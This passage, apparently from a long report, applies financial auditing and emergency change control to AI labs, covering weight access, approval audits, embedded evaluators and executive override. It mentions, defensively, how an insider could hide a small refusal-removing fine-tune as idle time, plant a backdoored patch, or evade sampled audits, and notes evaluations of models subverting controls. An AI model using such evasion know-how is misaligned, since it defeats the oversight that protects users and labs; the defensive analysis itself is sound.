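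The chapter also warns that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many session-recording tools, and that even a full recording can be hard to audit. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer narrow commands that each do one thing. A log entry that reads "stopped job 417" is much easier to check than a recording of three hours of typing. They also suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, because an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager's request.

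Model weights need the strictest of these rules. Since a later review can't undo a theft, a lab should require a second person's approval before any emergency access to weights. It could also split the offline keys between two people. That would make a lockout slower to fix, but a lab can probably tolerate an hour's delay better than a theft.

### How the fast route goes wrong

The fast route is easier than the normal one, so people are tempted to use it when there is no emergency. A team that starts its paperwork two days before a launch may call the deadline urgent when only its own schedule is at risk. Old, fragile systems can also cause many emergency changes. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow reports that, in the British regulator's review of technology changes, firms with less outdated technology made a smaller share of their changes as emergencies, and their changes were more likely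 to succeed.

Reviewers are especially likely to rubber-stamp a change that has already been released, because refusing it may mean undoing a repair that works, whereas refusing it before release would only delay it. They should therefore decide separately whether the change can stay and whether it was really an emergency. They can then accept a good fix and still record that the team misused the emergency process.

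Some emergency changes have no approval on record. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Mainframe Platform Configuration Compliance Controls Need Improvement* (2022) reports that the IRS could not document executive approval for two emergency changes in February and March 2022. The auditors considered the IRS's change management for its mainframes mostly effective, and the IRS agreed to their recommendation on emergency approvals. Without records, an auditor can't tell afterward whether anyone approved the changes.

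More recent audits have found related weaknesses in ordinary changes and access, although they don't examine emergency changes separately. The Illinois Office of the Auditor General's *System and Organization Controls Report and Report Required Under Government Auditing Standards* (2025) found that three people could both write and install changes to the state's payroll system. Two of 34 departed users kept their access past the deadline for removing it, and two accounts stayed active after an annual review had marked them for removal. An organisation that can't reliably remove access when people leave will probably also fail to remove emergency access, so setting that access to expire automatically is safer than relying on a reminder.

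The Florida Auditor General's *Florida Accounting Information Resource Subsystem (FLAIR) and Selected Information Technology General Controls* (2026) examined changes to the state's accounting system and found no evidence of code review for any of the six changes that required it. Managers explained that the developer and the assigned reviewer could agree to skip the review. For a related system, the only developer who knew enough to review the code was the one who had written it. Managers had also wrongly believed that users' checks after release would detect unauthorised changes. Checking that a report looks right doesn't show users what else the program does, so a retrospective review has to include the code.

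Organisations don't always accept such findings. In the VA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an accounting firm found that some changes to the Department of Veterans Affairs' mission-critical systems had not followed the standard procedure. The department rejected the recommendations, arguing that its existing programme and compensating controls met their intent. The auditors replied that many of those controls did not fully address the risk of untested or unauthorised changes.

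### Why a low failure rate can mislead

In the British regulator's figures, which Pinsent Masons reports, emergency changes caused incidents slightly less often than the average change, at 1.5 percent against 1.6 percent. The difference is only one incident per thousand changes, but there is no sign of the higher failure rate that might be expected when changes skip the usual checks.

The regulator suggested that firms may be more alert to risk when they make an emergency change. According to Simmons & Simmons, it also speculated that the result could arise because an incident is already open. If so, staff might record new problems under that incident, and the figure would understate how often emergency changes fail. Another possibility is that many of these changes are simple, such as restoring the previous day's version of a program. HSF Kramer notes that participants in the regulator's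 workshops still wanted experts to review emergency changes.

Mislabelling could also produce a low incident rate. Suppose that of 1,000 changes labelled as emergencies, only 100 are real ones, and 5 of those cause incidents. The other 900 are ordinary changes whose owners wanted to avoid the queue, and 10 of those cause incidents. The overall rate is 1.5 percent, although 5 percent of the real emergency changes caused incidents. A firm whose staff abuse the fast route can therefore have a lower rate than one whose staff use it properly.

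Nor is the rate evidence about misuse by insiders, because a dishonest employee who uses emergency access competently doesn't cause an incident.

### Emergencies that reduce or increase exposure

An AI lab could limit its emergency process to actions that reduce the harm a model could do, such as stopping a training run, restricting access or returning to an earlier model. Actions that increase the potential harm, such as launching early, restoring a withdrawn model or lifting a safeguard, would still need normal approval, even when urgent.

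| Urgent action | Effect on exposure | Route under this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Reduces it | One person on call can act |
| Suspend a user, tool or permission | Reduces it | One person on call can act |
| Return to an earlier model | Usually reduces it | Fast route, if the earlier model's approval is still valid |
| Restart a run or restore a withdrawn model | Increases it | Normal approval |
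| Lift a safeguard | Increases it | Normal approval |
| Launch before the review is finished | Increases it | Not allowed |

The best argument for the rule is that wrongly stopping a run does much less harm than wrongly releasing a dangerous model. Stopping the hypothetical 20,000-chip run for a day would waste $960,000 at $2 per chip-hour, but the lab could resume from the last checkpoint. After a day's release, the lab couldn't take back what users had learned from the model or done with it.

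The rule also means that a launch date can never count as an emergency, which removes the most tempting excuse for using the fast route. An employee who abused that route could disrupt the lab's work, but could not use it to release a model or weaken its safeguards. The lab can limit the route to narrow commands of the kind Google's engineers recommend, so that the person who stops a run never gets access to its weights.

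OpenAI followed a similar pattern after the Hugging Face break-in, when it stopped research jobs in bulk but restarted them case by case.

However, switching a system off or rolling it back isn't always safe. Google treats shutting down a service as a risky command that needs a second person's approval, because other systems and customers depend on it. Knight Capital's technicians spread a fault to seven healthy servers by removing the new code from them. An earlier model may also have a weakness that the current one fixed, so the table requires a valid approval for the earlier model.

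Lifting a safeguard can also be urgent. Suppose a faulty filter starts blocking first-aid instructions for people whose relatives have taken an overdose. People could die during the review, and the rule would forbid the obvious repair. The lab could prepare by getting advance approval to restore the previous version of each filter. The person on call could then return to a tested filter but couldn't switch filtering off.

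The rule is a good default because most urgent requests to increase exposure will be about schedules or revenue. It needs a narrow exception for cases where waiting would cause serious harm, and at least two people should have to approve the exception before anyone acts.

### A security patch that needs a new model

The hardest case is a repair that requires further training. Suppose hospitals use the lab's model to search patients' records, and an attacker discovers a phrase that makes the model reveal records from other hospitals. Filters catch only some versions of the phrase. The lab can fine-tune the model to resist the attack, but fine-tuning produces new weights, so the earlier tests of capability and behaviour are no longer valid. A full review could take 20 business days if the patched model needs new tests for dangerous capabilities.

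The lab can usually switch off record searches immediately, which reduces exposure, and move the patched model to the front of the normal queue. Hospitals lose the feature for a while, but the lab doesn't have to release an untested model.

If doctors can't safely work without the feature, the lab has to choose between a known leak and a model it hasn't fully tested. It could then use the exception, with these conditions:

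- The two approvers that any major change needs decide within 24 hours. Neither of them reported the flaw or worked on the patch.
- The patched model passes the automated tests, including the refusal test and a test of the attack itself.
- It replaces the old model only for the affected hospitals, with the same tools and permissions or fewer.
- Permission expires after five business days. If the approvers haven't renewed it on the basis of further test results, record searches stop.

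The first condition matters because an insider could plant a flaw, report it, and then offer a patch that contains hidden behaviour. Tests would probably miss that behaviour, so the approvers should also check the patch's training data. The expiry date keeps a temporary exception from becoming a permanent release, but it also requires the lab to warn the hospitals that the feature may disappear.

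A patch to the ordinary software around the model is much easier to handle. If the fault is in the program that checks which hospital a user belongs to, the lab can fix that program on the fast route without changing the weights.

### What a reviewer would track

Suppose the invented lab makes 90 emergency changes and 3,000 routine ones in a year. It has four product launches that year, and one engineer is on call each week. Someone who doesn't use the fast route reviews the figures.

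| Measure | Lab's figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency share | 90 changes, or about 3 percent | The lab's share in earlier years |
| Changes in the week before a launch | 27 of 90 | About 11, if emergencies followed the pattern of routine changes |
| Repeat use | 6 changes by an engineer who was on call for one week | An average of 1.7 for each week on call |
| Retrospective review within five business days | 80 of 90 | All 90 |
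| Changes judged not to be real emergencies | None of the 80 reviewed | A few, if reviewers are willing to criticise colleagues |

The right share of changes to send through the emergency route varies between organisations, so the trend in that share is more useful than its level. If the share doubled just after the lab added a step to its normal reviews, people would probably be using the emergency route to avoid that step. The lab might then need to speed up normal reviews as well as police the emergency route.

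The launch comparison assumes that 12 percent of routine changes happen in the four weeks before a launch, because the lab is busier then. Even with that allowance, 27 emergency changes are about two and a half times as many as expected. The reviewer should check how many separate incidents they came from. A single bad outage might have needed 15 of the changes, which would be much less suspicious than 27 unrelated changes labeled as emergencies.

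Reviewers should compare repeat users by emergency changes per week on call, because a ranking by total would put the people who were on call most at the top. At the average rate, an engineer who was on call for eight weeks would make about 14 emergency changes. An engineer who made six in one week is more unusual. That could be bad luck, or a sign that the engineer uses the emergency route because it is convenient, so the reviewer should check which systems the engineer opened and whether each incident needed that access.

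The time to review is the easiest figure to get wrong. If a lab reviewed 80 emergency changes in an average of two days and never reviewed another ten, a report could still give the average as two days. The lab should report the share of emergency changes it reviewed on time and the age of the oldest one still waiting. The reviewer should start with the ten unreviewed changes, since anyone with something to hide would want to avoid review.

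The IRS's possible measures also include the emergency change rate and the completion rate for post-implementation reviews. Its software may automatically close a change record that has been completed or pending for more than 60 days. A lab that copied this feature should exempt emergency changes that have not been reviewed, or the ten missing reviews would drop off the list of open work after two months.

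## Auditing whether the approvals worked

Most of the British firms whose boards approved nearly everything were confident in those boards, so a lab can't rely on its approvers' opinion of their own work. Financial auditors have a well-established way to test a control, and a lab could adopt most of it. But the usual samples are suited to finding recurring errors and would almost certainly miss a single malicious change.

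### How an auditor tests a control

An auditor tests a control's design and its operation separately. Suppose the lender requires a manager to approve each new interest rate. If the approval form doesn't include the loan contract, the manager has nothing to compare the rate with, so the design is ineffective even if the manager signs every form. If the form includes the contract but an untrained temp signs it, the control isn't operating effectively, though its design may be fine.

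Auditors often check the design of a control with a walkthrough. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning them at each important step. At a lab, an auditor could follow one training run from the proposal to the storage of the finished weights. An engineer might mention a practice missing from the written policy, such as that approvers usually sign off on overnight restarts the next morning.

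The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce.

| Test, weakest first | At the lender | At an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the manager whether she checks each rate | Ask an approver whether he read the capability forecast |
| Observation | Watch her check one | Sit in on an approval meeting |
| Inspection | Read the signed forms | Read the approvers' reasons and the test results they cite |
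| Re-performance | Compare the rates with the contracts again | Have another specialist decide from the same papers |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Observation covers only the occasions when staff knew somebody was watching. Inspection can show that the manager signed a form, but not whether she checked it carefully. The auditor can test that by re-performing the check. If a rate on a signed form doesn't match the contract, the manager's check failed, even if she remembers doing it.

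Re-performance is harder at a lab because two good specialists can disagree about whether a training run is safe to start, while two clerks will seldom disagree about whether a contract specifies 6 percent. The specialist who repeats the review also shouldn't know how the run turned out, because a danger can look obvious in hindsight. Some parts of the decision are easy to repeat, such as comparing the configuration hash or checking whether a score was within the forecast range.

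A lack of errors doesn't prove that a control works. Paragraph B9 of *AS 2201* requires the auditor to test the control directly, although a clean record can affect how much testing is needed. The lender's rate table may be correct only because nobody with access has tried to change it. Similarly, a lab may have released 15 models without a disaster because its approvers are good or because the models weren't very dangerous.

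An audit of model approvals should cover the whole year, unlike a financial auditor's opinion on internal control, which applies as of a particular date, normally the end of the company's financial year. If management replaces a broken control in September and the new one has run long enough to test, the auditor doesn't have to test the old one for that opinion. This is reasonable for annual accounts because accountants can still correct them before publication. But if a lab started an unapproved run in March, the weights would still exist in December, even if the lab had since fixed its procedure.

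### From a deficiency to an adverse opinion

When auditors find a deficiency, they judge how likely it is to let a misstatement through and how large that misstatement could be, even if none has happened.

Suppose the subscription company earns $120 million in revenue and $20 million in profit before tax. By a common rule of thumb, an error becomes material at 5 percent of that profit, or $1 million. The auditor finds that the programmers can install their own changes to the revenue program. None has done so, but all $120 million passes through the program. If an untested change introduced a mistake like the one with the free months, which overstated revenue by $200,000 a month, the error would reach $1 million in five months.

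The auditor then looks for compensating controls, which count only if they are precise enough to catch a material misstatement. The finance director compares revenue with the forecast each month and investigates any difference above 5 percent. Monthly revenue is about $10 million, so differences below $500,000 are not investigated, and the check would miss this error all year. An accountant who recalculated 40 randomly chosen contracts a month would do much better, because if one contract in ten were wrong, the sample would have a 98.5 percent chance of including at least one. A dishonest programmer might still evade this check by learning which contracts the accountant would pick. The PCAOB has auditors vary their own tests from year to year, partly to make them less predictable.

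Without the recalculation, the company probably has a material weakness. Several lesser deficiencies affecting the same account can also add up to one. Either way, the auditor has to give an adverse opinion, meaning the company's internal control is not effective. The auditor can still conclude that the accounts themselves are fairly presented. If management restricts the auditor's work, the auditor has to disclaim an opinion or withdraw.

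### What a sample of 25 can find

Auditors often test about 25 instances of a control that operates many times a year. Suppose an auditor picks 25 of the invented lab's 3,000 routine changes at random and finds a valid approval for each. If a share *p* of the changes lacked approval, the chance of 25 clean results would be (1 − *p*)^25. This falls to 10 percent when *p* is about 8.8 percent. The auditor can therefore be 90 percent confident that no more than about 8.8 percent of the changes lacked approval, but that could still be 264 changes.

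This is often good enough in finance. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation, and a few unapproved edits to an invoice layout are unlikely to distort the accounts.

Finding no violations in a sample of 25 changes is less reassuring at an AI lab than in a Sarbanes-Oxley audit. If 30 of a lab's 3,000 changes (1 percent) skipped approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 78 percent of the time. The auditor would have to test about 220 changes for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that skipped approval.

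An insider may need only one harmful change. A random sample of 25 out of 3,000 changes has about a 0.8 percent chance of including it, and the auditor would have to examine 2,700 to raise that chance to 90 percent. Sampling, like random rechecks of risk ratings, is better at finding repeated failures, such as a team that never files tickets on Fridays.

Because there are only five frontier runs a year, the auditor should examine all of them. An outside specialist who spent 40 hours repeating each launch decision, the same time the lab allows each approver, would need 200 hours for all five. Five good results would still be weak evidence about the following year, because a process that failed 37 percent of the time would produce five in a row about one time in ten.

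### Comparing every change with the approvals

The lab should compare every change found in its live systems with the approval records, rather than a sample. Sampling saves time when a person has to read each document, but software can compare two lists of 3,000 entries in seconds.

As in the review after a release, the auditor has to get the list of changes from the systems themselves, because reading every ticket would not reveal a change made without one.

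For the invented lab, the list would combine the release log, the system prompt history, the log of permission changes and the cluster's job log. Software would match each entry to an approval by its configuration hash rather than by ticket number alone, since someone could attach an old ticket number to a new change. It would also check that the approval came before the change, that the approver wasn't the requester, and that the change was in the right tier. If 40 changes didn't match, and 38 of those turned out to be typing errors or late paperwork, the auditor could spend a week investigating the other two.

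An insider who can edit the job log can delete an unapproved run from it, so the auditor needs a second record that different people control. That record could be the cluster's total computing time. A cluster of 20,000 chips has 480,000 chip-hours a day, and the recorded jobs, maintenance and idle time should add up to that figure. The imaginary 60-day run used the whole cluster, so deleting it from the log would leave an obvious gap. But the fine-tune that removed a model's refusals took only 640 chip-hours, about 0.1 percent of one day's capacity, which could easily pass for idle time. To find a job that small, the auditor could start from the log of who read the frontier model's weights, because nobody can fine-tune a model without reading them.

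This comparison finds unapproved changes but misses bad changes that someone approved, such as one an insider got a friend to sign. The auditor therefore also has to re-perform a sample of approvals, mostly from the major tier, to check whether the reviews were sound.

### How well financial auditors do this

The PCAOB inspects audit firms each year by reviewing a selection of their audits. *Does "Catching Up" on Technology Affect the Effectiveness of Increased Regulation?*, an analysis of inspection reports from 2019 to 2024, found a persistent weakness in auditors' work on computer systems. Among the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), the share of audits with IT-related deficiencies rose from 6.78 percent in 2019 to 11.74 percent in 2023, then declined in 2024. Other firms had higher rates, which peaked at 17.42 percent in 2022.

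These were faults in the auditors' work, not necessarily in the companies' systems. Auditors often failed to properly test automated controls and the IT general controls that support them, and they evaluated system-generated reports poorly. A list of changes from a lab's cluster is also a system-generated report, so even experienced auditors might accept an incomplete list.

The latest inspection results look much better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) tracks the share of inspected Big Four audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. That share was 26 percent in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. At Ernst & Young, it fell from 37 percent to 5 percent in two years.

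According to the analysis, the odds that chance alone produced the overall fall from 2024 to 2025 are 1 in 14,000, and the audits are unlikely to have improved so quickly. Had the earlier trend continued, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce staff. The PCAOB had published a study explaining the previous year's improvement, but none for this much larger one. The dates of the four reports also span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, so one possible explanation is that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings.

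The analysis describes this as speculation about a confidential process. The PCAOB may also have chosen different kinds of audits to inspect. A low number of findings could mean good work or lenient inspectors, and outsiders can't tell which. They face the same problem with an approval board that refuses nothing. An inspector of AI auditors would be more credible if it published how many draft findings it had dropped and why.

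### Internal audit at AI labs

An AI lab could start with its own auditors. In 2023, Jonas Schuett, who had earlier applied the banks' three lines of defence to AI, argued that frontier developers need an internal audit function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) credits him as one of the first to propose internal audit for organisational risks that model tests don't cover. Schuett also warned that audits could slow releases, that few auditors have the technical knowledge, and that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders.

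Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model-level audits cover questions such as whether dangerous-capability tests are valid. System-level audits cover access controls, logging and the protection of weights, and governance-level audits cover release gates, escalation and who can override a decision. Auditing approvals falls mostly under the second and third levels. Audits at these levels are also cheaper and stay valid for longer, because a lab changes its approval rules less often than its models. They found little evidence that any outside assurance in 2025 covered whether labs complied with their own safety frameworks.

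The lab pays its internal auditors, who report to the board and normally publish nothing. In principle they can see everything, but giving auditors access to code and logs adds a security risk, so Gomez and colleagues suggest tiered access, secure rooms and time limits. They also discuss how often to audit. Major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could come after three releases. The comparison with approval records could instead run every day, with people investigating only the mismatches.

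Internal auditors would be well placed to find mistakes and unapproved changes by junior staff. They are less effective at checking executives who can influence their careers, even if the board formally hires the auditors.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two labs began giving outsiders much deeper access in 2026. Anthropic has given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, company equipment, office space and internal tools similar to those its own risk assessment teams use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам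 зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic had more freedom to redact METR's first large assessment from inside the company, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff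 spent eleven weeks on the work and held about 15 interviews.

Redaction on this scale would be normal in finance, where an auditor's published opinion includes very little of the evidence. Investors accept this partly because PCAOB inspectors can read the auditor's files. No public body regularly inspects METR's files, so readers have to trust METR's account of what it saw.

Critics also question METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably rule METR out, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. These ties matter more when an assessor judges whether a risk is acceptable than when it compares hashes,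 because someone else can repeat the comparison. Anthropic's power to withdraw access is a problem for both kinds of work.

Paying evaluators creates a different conflict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the principle that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. It aims to publish a proposal for government support by December 15, 2026.

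Listed companies pay their auditors too, so payment alone doesn't disqualify an assessor. But a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, the auditor has to follow published standards, and the PCAOB can punish a firm that doesn't. Accenture has no comparable regulator for this work and could lose a large customer.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations for six weeks. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. In *OpenAI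 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. The staff can see a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, with the models' raw reasoning, selected evaluations and safety case documents. OpenAI can have non-public information redacted, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee will get the full report. Transluce will also disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. Disclosing refusals is a good substitute for the rule that makes a financial auditor withhold an opinion when management restricts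 the work, as long as Transluce is willing to withhold its own conclusion when a refusal is serious enough.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and it expects to deepen the arrangements.

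Internal messages would be important evidence in an audit of approvals. If managers settled a launch in a private chat on Monday and held the approval meeting on Thursday, the formal record would show a proper approval and no sign of the earlier decision.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A financial auditor must also corroborate what employees say, but wouldn't count management's confirmation as independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which gives readers some warning.

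| | Who pays | What the assessor can see | What the assessor may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor | The company | Whatever the audit needs; otherwise no opinion | An opinion, with little of the evidence |
| Internal auditor at a lab | The lab | In principle everything, with tighter rules for sensitive material | Normally nothing; the board gets the report |
| METR at Anthropic | No payment from Anthropic for the November assessment | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Its findings, after redactions |
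| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing | Selected models, evaluations and documents | Findings on released models, after redactions |

Most of this work examines how models behave and whether monitoring catches misbehavior, not whether the right people approved each run. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest, because Anthropic's chief executive said embedded evaluators are meant, among other things, to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

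Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Each developer must commission its own audit, so it will presumably pay the auditor, as listed companies do. The auditor will need the cluster's logs as well as the approval tickets to find a run that nobody approved. It will also need a standard for deciding which failures are serious enough to count. The public will need to see at least the auditor's conclusion and any limits on the work.

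### A material weakness in model approvals

Model approvals have no agreed standard of "safe enough" and no equivalent of materiality, which financial auditors use to decide which errors matter. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist even for embedded evaluations. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but that description won't establish whether an approval process is good enough.

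Under a definition adapted from accounting, a lab would have a material weakness if there were a reasonable possibility that a frontier run or release could go ahead without a valid approval, or with an approval that was unlikely to catch problems. The definition has to include the second case because a lab can approve a release without testing for the relevant problem, as OpenAI did when it approved the GPT-4o update without a deployment evaluation for sycophancy.

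It could instead refer to the lab's written criteria, but then a lab with vague criteria would hardly ever have a material weakness. Labs would need a common minimum that none of them could lower. A better version would be:

A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the lab will start a frontier run, expose a frontier model's weights or put such a model into use when its own criteria or the common minimum forbid it, and that nobody will find out in time to prevent serious or irreversible harm.

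The last part replaces the dollar threshold. It also limits which compensating controls count, since a weekly log check would detect the theft of model weights too late.

| Case | Material weakness? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 30 unapproved changes, by a route that accepts only new dates and product names | No | Nobody can use that route for a dangerous change |
| The same 30, by a route that accepts any edit to a prompt | Yes, if the prompt holds important safeguards | Somebody could remove a safeguard the same way |
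| One administrator can copy frontier weights alone, but hasn't | Yes | Finding out later can't bring back the copy |
| Grok's prompt, February 2025 | Depends on what an edit could have done | One employee could change it alone, and users noticed only after it went live |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Depends on the meaning of "serious" | No deployment evaluation covered a prohibited behaviour, but OpenAI reversed the update within days |
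| OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in | Yes | It depended on a capability forecast that was too low |

The definition gives sensible answers in the clear cases. It treats the administrator's access as serious before anything has gone wrong, and it doesn't condemn a lab for 30 harmless lapses. The GPT-4o case shows that someone has to decide in advance what "serious" means. The update probably qualifies if the term includes encouraging a number of users to stop taking medication, but it doesn't qualify if the term covers only mass casualties or the loss of control over a model. Regulators should set this threshold, since a lab has an interest in a high one.

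The last case is easier to judge with hindsight. Even without predicting which model would escape, an auditor could have checked before the break-in how often OpenAI's earlier forecasts had been too low, and asked what would limit the damage if the next forecast was wrong.

"Reasonable possibility" is harder to define. The PCAOB sets no percentage and leaves the judgment to auditors, who can draw on decades of misstatements at thousands of companies. Auditors of AI labs would have a few dozen incidents at most. Before a law attached penalties to the definition, several audit teams could apply it separately to the same 20 case files. If the teams disagreed on half of the files, the definition wouldn't be ready.

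An auditor should also reach separate conclusions on errors and on misuse by insiders. In a single overall conclusion, good results on errors could obscure weak protection against insiders.

Finally, publishing a weakness can help somebody exploit it. If an auditor announced that one administrator could copy a lab's weights, thieves would know whom to bribe. The lab could publish the adverse opinion and the general type of weakness immediately, give the details to the board and the regulator, and publish those details once it had fixed the weakness. It should also have a deadline for the fix, or it could keep the details secret indefinitely by leaving the weakness in place.

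## When executives overrule the controls

A chief executive who wants a false interest rate in the lender's accounts can tell the manager who approves rates to sign off on it. Accountants call it management override when senior people set aside a control that everyone else must follow. The PCAOB concedes in *AS 2201* that a company's safeguards can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

*Fraudulent Financial Reporting: 1998–2007* (2010), a study that COSO commissioned, covers 347 cases in which the SEC alleged accounting fraud. The SEC named the chief executive, the finance chief or both in 89 percent of them. The SEC may prefer to pursue senior people, so the share among all frauds could be lower, but controls that bind only junior staff would clearly miss many frauds.

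### The Act's safeguards

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to vouch for the accounts and the controls. Under Section 906, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the legal requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful.

Section 301 requires an audit committee of independent directors, who may not take any money from the company beyond their directors' fees. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. It must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report doubts about the accounts. Stock exchanges excuse companies with a controlling shareholder from several other rules on independent directors, but not from the audit committee requirement.

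Section 806 prohibits a public company from punishing an employee for reporting what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. It protects reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who wins a retaliation case gets their job back and receives the pay they lost.

The PCAOB requires auditors to evaluate a company's controls against override. It suggests looking at late or unusual ledger entries, transactions outside the normal course of business, deals with related parties, management's estimates, and the pressures on managers to falsify results. Fraud by senior management is an indicator of a material weakness, even if the sum is trivial. Poor oversight of the accounts by the audit committee is another indicator, and an auditor who finds it must tell the full board in writing.

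A lab's auditor could work from a similar list. It might include training runs outside the research plan, permissions granted at an executive's request, capability forecasts revised the day before a vote, and bonuses that depend on a launch date.

### HealthSouth and the value of a signature

HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals in Alabama, overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion, starting in 1996. Its accounting staff invented thousands of ledger entries and kept many below $5,000 because they believed the outside auditor didn't examine entries that small.

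In 2003 Richard Scrushy, the founder, became the first chief executive charged with false certification under the Act. All five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. One had secretly recorded him for the FBI. Scrushy's lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had run the fraud and lied to him about it. In June 2005, the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts.

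Prosecutors had to prove that Scrushy knew the accounts were false, and his signature couldn't prove that. In 2009 an Alabama judge held him responsible in a shareholders' lawsuit, which had a lower standard of proof, and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

The certificate had more effect on Weston Smith, the finance chief in 2002. He testified that he had resisted signing but then gave in, and he pleaded guilty to false certification. Requiring a personal signature can make a subordinate hesitate and lead him to testify later, but here it didn't stop the fraud.

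Prosecutors have rarely used section 906 since then. No chief executive of a major American bank faced a charge under it over the 2008 financial crisis. One reason is probably that it adds little. A prosecutor who can prove that an executive knew about a fraud can usually charge wire fraud or securities fraud instead, and both already carry maximum sentences of 20 years or more.

At an AI lab, someone who signed a certificate naming the approvers of every large run would find it harder to plead ignorance than Scrushy did.

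### What happens to people who report

WorldCom's fraud came to light because Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, bypassed her superior, finance chief Scott Sullivan. He asked her to postpone her review of entries that recorded running costs as investments, and she took the matter to the chair of the board's audit committee instead. About two weeks later, WorldCom dismissed Sullivan and disclosed the fraud. This was before the Act, whose section 301 now gives employees of every listed company a similar route to the audit committee.

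Employees are an important source of such discoveries. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. But in 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their job significantly changed.

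Few of the first employees who relied on the Act's protection against retaliation won their cases. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) found that in the first three years, employees won 3.6 percent of claims before the Labor Department's investigators and 6.5 percent of appeals to its judges. Many lost on legal points, such as missing the 90-day deadline, before anyone weighed the evidence of retaliation. Others settled, so these win rates understate how many got something.

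The law has improved since. Congress doubled the deadline to 180 days in 2010. In 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that an employee need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer can still win if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

### DOGE staff in the Treasury's payment systems

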